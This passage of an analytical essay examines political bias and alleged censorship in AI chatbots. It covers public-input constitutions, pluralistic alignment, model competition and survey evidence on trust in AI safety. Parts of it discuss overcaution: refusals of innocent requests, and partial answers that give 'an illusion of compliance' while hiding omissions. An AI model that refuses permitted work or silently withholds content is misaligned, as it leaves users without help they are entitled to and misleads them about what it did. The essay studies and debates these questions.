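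Ball and Hackemann propose giving independent auditors access to the policies, methods and data behind a model. They think lawmakers could extend the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. They acknowledge that a state-run audit is little help when the state is the censor. For that case they want tests that don't need the developer's cooperation and that cover authoritarian leanings as well as left and right ones.

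### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write principles for a model. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, recruited about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

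Polis grouped the participants by how they voted. The researchers kept statements with broad support across the groups, merged duplicates and rewrote the statements for training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, but the two models' answers to survey questions about politics reflected similar views.

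The selection method may partly explain that last result, since statements that progressives supported and conservatives opposed were unlikely to survive. The method is good at finding principles that most people can accept, such as giving balanced information, but it leaves disputes over what counts as balanced. Anthropic chose the platform, the sample and the final wording. It later added a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and kept control of the rest of the document.

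In a 2025 exercise it calls collective alignment, OpenAI used public input to revisit its existing Model Spec. The company gave more than 1,000 people in various countries requests that involved value judgements, each with several possible answers. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, then used the disagreements between the model's rankings and the participants' to propose changes to the document.

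Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit their input with several improvements to the parts of the September 2025 edition on safety limits and truth-seeking. But OpenAI turned down some changes. Participants were more willing than the company to let models write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI kept its restriction because it feared large-scale manipulation. That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows that OpenAI had the final say when it disagreed with the public about political speech.

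In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it gave no details of a new round. It did not credit any public input exercise in its notes on the August edition. According to Infobae, it invited comments from anyone when it released the October edition. People who write to a company about its behaviour document are probably not very representative of the public, so this is a weaker form of consultation than the survey.

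A better survey would answer only part of the criticism. The Dossier's complaint that nobody voted on Anthropic's constitution would be much weaker if a representative sample had approved it. But a majority can also vote for a model to refuse requests from an unpopular minority, and a civil libertarian would object to that however representative the sample was.

### Several answers to one question

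Pluralistic alignment tries to avoid settling on one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a given population would.

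Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her state should abolish the death penalty. In her state, 55% of adults want to keep it, 35% want to abolish it and 10% are unsure.

An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the arguments about retribution, deterrence, wrongful convictions and cost in one reply. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for by default. This approach gives her the most information, but the reply is long and may not help her decide. Somebody also has to choose which views are reasonable. The model might leave out support for public executions, for instance, or the view that the state should abolish prisons too.

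With a steerable model, she could ask for the best case from the perspective of a victim's family or a Catholic bishop. This respects her freedom to explore, and both companies allow a good deal of steering. But she can only request perspectives she knows about, and the company decides which ones to allow. The model may also caricature the perspective she requests. Catholics disagree about the death penalty, and Santurkar and colleagues found that some models express only the dominant opinion within a group.

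A distributionally pluralistic model would give the case for keeping the death penalty in 55% of conversations, give the case for abolition in 35% and express uncertainty in the rest. This would represent everyone across the state but serve her badly, because if she asked once she would get only one of these responses, chosen by chance. Even if she asked in three separate conversations, she would have about a 27% chance (0.65³) of never seeing the case for abolition. Her state's opinions also differ from the country's and the world's, so the company would have to choose whose opinions to match.

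Ordinary preference training would not produce that spread. Among people with a view, 61% want to keep the death penalty. If annotators split the same way and β is 0.1, then by the formula given earlier, a model that started out favouring each side equally often would end up favouring the death penalty in about 99% of its answers.

Matching the public's beliefs is also a poor way to handle facts. If 20% of the state's adults wrongly believed that it had already abolished the death penalty, a model that matched them would give one user in five that false answer. Distributional pluralism makes more sense for a researcher simulating a survey than for someone seeking advice.

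Tests suggest that current models do none of this very well. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,209 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. On average, the models covered about 35% to 41% of the distinct viewpoints. A short answer will inevitably leave some views out, but this is a low score for the form of pluralism closest to the companies' own rules.

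For the distributional form, Sorensen and colleagues found that base models often matched the spread of people's survey answers better than post-trained models did. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that models could describe a group's opinions more accurately than they could reproduce them over many answers. So the woman might learn more by asking a model what people in her state think than by having it imitate them.

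In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training can also make models harder to steer, by reducing their ability to adapt to examples of a particular person's or group's judgements. Training models on data from many tasks on which people give different answers improved both steerability and the match with people's answers. The technique seems promising, but a company would still decide whether to use it and choose the data.

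### Choosing another model

If no model can be perfectly neutral, several models with different faults might protect users better than one designed to please everyone. Ball and Hackemann argue that knowing a model's slant does little for people who have no other model to choose.

The benefit of having several models to choose from depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of four developers has a 20% chance of training its model to leave out a particular argument about the death penalty. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four leave it out is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so somebody who consulted all four would almost certainly find the argument. If the developers use the same text, the same kinds of annotators and the same ideas about harm, that chance could be close to 20%. Most leading models lean the same way, which suggests they are far from independent.

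Diversity also does less for people who use only one chatbot, because they have a 20% chance of missing the argument either way. A single, carefully neutral model that left it out only 5% of the time would serve them better. But when that model left the argument out, nobody else would see it either. With several models, somebody is likely to notice what is missing and tell others. This is probably the best reason to prefer diversity, and a free press helps people who read only one newspaper in the same way.

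A few firms dominate the market, though, and new ones face high costs. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government with a large market can make every developer who wants access accept its rules, as China once did with Google's search results. Users might then find the same restriction in every chatbot available to them.

OpenAI relies on competition in deciding how much freedom to give developers, expecting those who restrict their users too heavily to lose out to rivals. That may hold for chatbots people choose for themselves, but a pupil using her school's chatbot or an employee using his firm's has no such choice, and may not know which company made the model. OpenAI says users can always go to ChatGPT, but this only helps people who realise that something is missing and are allowed to use it.

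Open weights make competition easier, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that Perplexity had trained further to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity didn't need permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government, or have to pay for training a model from scratch. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

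People who can modify open weights can also remove refusals about making pathogens, and the developer can't recall the copies. Open weights therefore make more sense as a remedy for political restrictions than as a policy for every model. They also don't give everyone equal power, because most people will use a version that another company has modified and hosts, and will depend on that company's judgement instead. If the original developer removed a subject from the training text, somebody would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

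Another objection is that people may choose models that agree with them. A conservative might use Gab's Arya and a progressive might use a chatbot that never challenges her, and each could become more confident and less informed. Fisher and colleagues raised a similar worry about models that match a user's politics. The risk seems greater with a chatbot than with a newspaper, because a chatbot can answer every objection in private and adapt its replies to the reader.

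A single dominant model might not avoid this, since it could learn each user's politics and flatter each one accordingly. OpenAI's rule against inferring a preferred viewpoint is meant to prevent that, and competing developers could adopt the same rule while differing in other ways. Ball and Hackemann also want schools and public campaigns to teach people to look for manipulation and choose models deliberately. They cite evidence that short lessons can help people recognise false information, but spotting a false claim is easier than noticing that a fluent answer omits the other side.

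## What the censorship charge does to public trust in safety work

A user who dislikes a chatbot's rules may switch to another model and forget about it. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe fear a worse outcome, in which a user who is refused in the name of "safety" decides that AI safety means controlling opinion. That user would then ignore researchers who use the same words to warn about engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control.

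*Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage* made this argument in 2022, before ChatGPT, on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. In its opening example, a company boasts about the freedom its new model offers, then blocks a fairly innocent request and threatens to suspend the user's account. The user's next request produces offensive output anyway. The author compared this to "hygiene theater" in the Covid-19 pandemic, visible precautions that did little good and reduced people's trust in public health institutions. The author expected that if companies kept presenting such filters as safety, the public would dismiss the whole field of AI safety, and politicians and business leaders would avoid working with it.

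The post recommended that developers block as little as they ethically can, and say so when they block something to avoid a lawsuit. The author thought users would resent this explanation less than a company claiming to know what was best for them. The post also recommended that researchers use different terms for preventing extinction and for reducing bias, and explain their real aims to journalists. The author cited a few tweets as evidence and admitted to relying partly on intuition.

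Commenters criticised the evidence. One noted that each tweet had fewer than 1,000 likes, and another claimed they could find two opposing tweets for each one in the post. A third doubted that many influential people understood both kinds of safety, disliked the content rules and sympathised with the work on extinction, yet still confused the two. Someone replied that such people were common enough to be a stereotype. The third commenter's doubt is reasonable, because blocked images can't reduce sympathy for extinction work among people who never took catastrophe seriously.

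Another commenter pointed out that companies have motives besides liability. A deepfake can hurt someone who never used the product, and OpenAI might care about that. If so, blaming the lawyers for every restriction would be dishonest.

The post also drew an ethical objection. It recommended removing sexual material from the training data rather than blocking requests for it, because users would find removal less oppressive. A commenter described this as advice on getting censorship past people without their noticing. He wanted developers to make any censorship blatant, so that users could trust that nobody was fooling them.

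### Refusals annoy people

Experiments clearly support one part of the argument, that people dislike refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate 3,840 answers to requests that might be harmful. They assigned each participant an innocent motive to imagine for some requests and a malicious one for others. Flat refusals scored worst on satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers, which gave general information but no usable details, cut the bad reactions by more than half. The imagined motive had almost no effect by itself.

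Unlike the commenter who wanted blatant censorship, participants preferred the kind of restriction that is hardest to notice. The partial answers never mentioned that anything was missing, and Zheng and colleagues describe them as creating "an illusion of compliance". A developer who wants contented users will therefore be tempted to use soft censorship, even if its critics would rather have an honest refusal.

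People may even prefer a false answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants 18 chatbot responses each, including correct answers, false answers and, depending on the group, no, few or many refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Those who saw refusals rated the chatbot's definite answers as no more accurate than did those who saw none.

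In the experiment, explanations made refusals more satisfying only when there were few refusals. An honest statement about legal risk might therefore help a chatbot that seldom refuses. That is a guess, because the explanations tested concerned missing or conflicting information, and the researchers avoided political questions.

Neither experiment measured what participants thought of AI companies or safety research. A person can resent a refusal without forming any theory about who controls opinion. Many people have also never had a chatbot refuse a request. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, that about half of American adults don't use chatbots. If those people think that AI safety is censorship, they probably got the idea from the news or from someone they know.

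### Accusations of bias reduce trust a little

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear such accusations. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. In December 2025 and January 2026, each had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to change their mind.

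Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed, while a control group read nothing. In the strongest version, readers also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (scale from 0 to 4) | Loss of persuasion against the control group |
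|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Data skewed towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the picture of Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

ChatGPT still changed many minds after the strongest warning. But people who saw that warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests it made them defensive. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by a tenth of a standard deviation. If trust scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 53% chance that a random person from the control group would report more trust than a random person who saw the warning, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

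This is the best evidence that political accusations reduce trust, because participants were randomly assigned to see the warnings. But DiGiuseppe and Robison measured trust in chatbots just after a conversation, not trust in the people who warn about AI's dangers. Accusations that lower trust in chatbots could even raise trust in those people, because someone who has just heard that ChatGPT favors their political opponents may be more willing to believe that its makers are building something dangerous.

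The accusation also hadn't spread very far. Most people in the control group, who saw no warning, had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party.

Other evidence on perceived slant is thinner. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that more users trust models that take a more neutral stance. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, cites interviews from October 2025 in which chatbot users said they generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. The group thinks this trust is misplaced and that users don't recognise the slant. If users don't recognise it, it can hardly be turning them against safety research.

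### Democrats have become the more distrustful party

Conservatives have made most of the complaints about "woke AI", so if the charge had done much damage to public trust, the damage should show up among Republicans. Three surveys from 2026 give results by party: Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which includes the wording of the questions about confidence; a Harris poll that Axios (2026) reported; and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*.

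| Survey | Sample and date | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 53% | 65% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | Little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 61% | 74% |
| Axios | Harris poll, published May 2026 | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 44% | 35% |
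| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, 6–16 March 2026 | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% |

Democrats were more negative on every question, though the small gap in the last row could be due to chance. In 2024, Pew had found no meaningful difference between the parties' confidence in companies. Over the same two years, the share of Republicans with little confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose 20 points.

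The change in views of regulation probably has more to do with who is president than with anything a chatbot wrote. Axios suggests that President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring his party and that young voters, who lean left, fear for their jobs, but both explanations are interpretations of a correlation.

These results make it unlikely that the censorship charge is the main cause of public distrust in AI companies. They can't rule out a narrower effect, because none of the surveys included a question about safety research. For example, a Republican may view OpenAI more favorably than in 2024 and still regard its safety staff as censors.

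### Speech limits and safety rules are both popular

FIRE (2026) polled 1,000 Americans in January 2026 and found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI. The same percentage were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human expression that uses AI. The shares who were "very" or "extremely" concerned were 41% and 35%, respectively.

An earlier poll shows the same mixture. FIRE's *AI and Political Campaigns Survey Toplines* (2025) covers 2,005 registered voters. About 47% put free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content got through, but 60% thought AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. FIRE campaigns for free speech, and its summaries reflect that. Its press release said Americans "strongly believe" lawmakers should put free speech first, which overstates the 47% result.

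People also seem to allow AI less freedom of speech than they allow each other. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank, surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024. Reason reports that 53% of the American respondents supported government regulation of AI-generated speech and only 21.5% tolerated sensitive AI content such as deepfakes of politicians. The think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, told Latham that most Americans would let a person insult the flag but far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so.

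All these questions concern what people make with AI and what governments forbid. They don't cover a company's chatbot refusing a lawful request, which is what critics usually complain about, so they can't show whether the public shares that complaint.

Support for safety rules looks strong too. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found in July 2025 that majorities of both parties backed three rules for AI systems that make life-changing decisions, such as those in healthcare or banking. Majorities of both also backed two rules on deepfakes and a treaty against weapons that fire autonomously. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters want 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection", but that wording also includes people who care only about jobs.

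*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a better method, in which people in seven countries chose between hypothetical policies that combined different features. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Emphasising safety over innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy. That was about four times the effect of having governments rather than private bodies in charge, or of making the rules international.

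*Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. This result is correlational, but it counts against the idea that people who lose faith in AI companies also stop wanting safety rules. They might well want more. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (Washington Times, 2026). Those who view it negatively have little reason to oppose rules for it.

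These surveys can't establish whether the dispute has damaged public support, because they don't track the same questions from before it began. They also leave out the rules that safety researchers care about most, such as limits on systems that might escape human control. Respondents can also understand "safety" in either of its two senses, so someone who chose a policy for its emphasis on safety may have been thinking of pathogens or of rude jokes.

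There seems to be no published experiment on the word "safety" itself, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could show one group a refusal that cites "AI safety", another the same refusal citing legal risk, and a third an ordinary answer, then ask everyone about rules against AI-designed pathogens. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect as small as the drop in trust that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would take roughly 1,600 people per group.

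### Two governments drop the word

The 2022 post expressed as much concern about politicians as about the public, and there is more evidence about politicians. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was already testing models for several of those dangers, so it gave up less than the announcement implied.

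The AI Security Institute didn't abandon political questions entirely. It has published a survey of 2,499 British adults, conducted around the time of the 2024 general election, before the institute took its new name. The survey found that 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information. In its account of the survey, the institute warns that chatbots could erode trust in democracy if they spread misinformation or political bias at scale.

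In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models, by voluntary agreement, for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also check rival countries' models for foreign influence and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

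Both governments thus kept testing for grave dangers after they stopped calling the work "safety". Supporters of separate vocabulary could take this as proof that the word had become a handicap and that the work can continue without it. But the Trump administration also wanted to free AI companies from regulation, and might have changed the institute's purpose even without complaints about chatbot refusals. Lutnick's remark shows that officials found the censorship charge useful, but it doesn't show that the charge caused the decision.

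### Safetywashing

People may instead distrust safety language because companies use it to sell products and protect themselves. Critics call this "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The 2022 post already suggested that companies blocked content mainly to avoid blame, and argued that a company that really believed its model was dangerous would not release it.

OpenAI later lent some support to the suspicion by listing protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. This is close to the candour the post recommended, though nobody has measured whether it made users trust the company more.

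Safetywashing fits the surveys better than the censorship charge does, because it gives people in both parties a reason for distrust. Some of the anger on the left has nothing to do with refusals. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, partly a response to campaign donations by AI companies and their executives. But fears about jobs and privacy fit the surveys as well. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about seven in ten adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. No survey here asked whether people thought companies' safety claims were sincere, so the case for safetywashing as a cause of public distrust is also mostly opinion.

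Not every safety commitment is a sales pitch. Anthropic lost defence business by refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Even if the dispute was good publicity, as a cynic could argue, a company that only wanted publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it.

### Other words for safety

If the shared word "safety" is the problem, researchers could use another one. A commenter under the 2022 post noted that social media companies had long used "trust and safety" for work on pornography and racism, so people who worry about extinction have no special claim to "safety". He suggested that they leave the word to the platforms.

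Another commenter preferred "security", which sounded more prestigious. Someone objected that boat security means stopping thieves, while boat safety means stopping passengers from falling overboard, and that alignment was more like boat safety. The reply was that an advanced AI would itself be the adversary, as if the boat could think.

Calling the work "security" would distinguish preventing disasters from enforcing manners, but Lutnick accused censors of hiding behind national security, and China's chatbot rules use a single word for safety and security while requiring political control. A new name also can't separate disaster prevention from speech restrictions when the same work involves both, as training a model to refuse help with pathogens does.

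Researchers can't make other people use their terms the way they do. In 2024, Axios compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but defines differently. By then Elon Musk was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing the guardrails.
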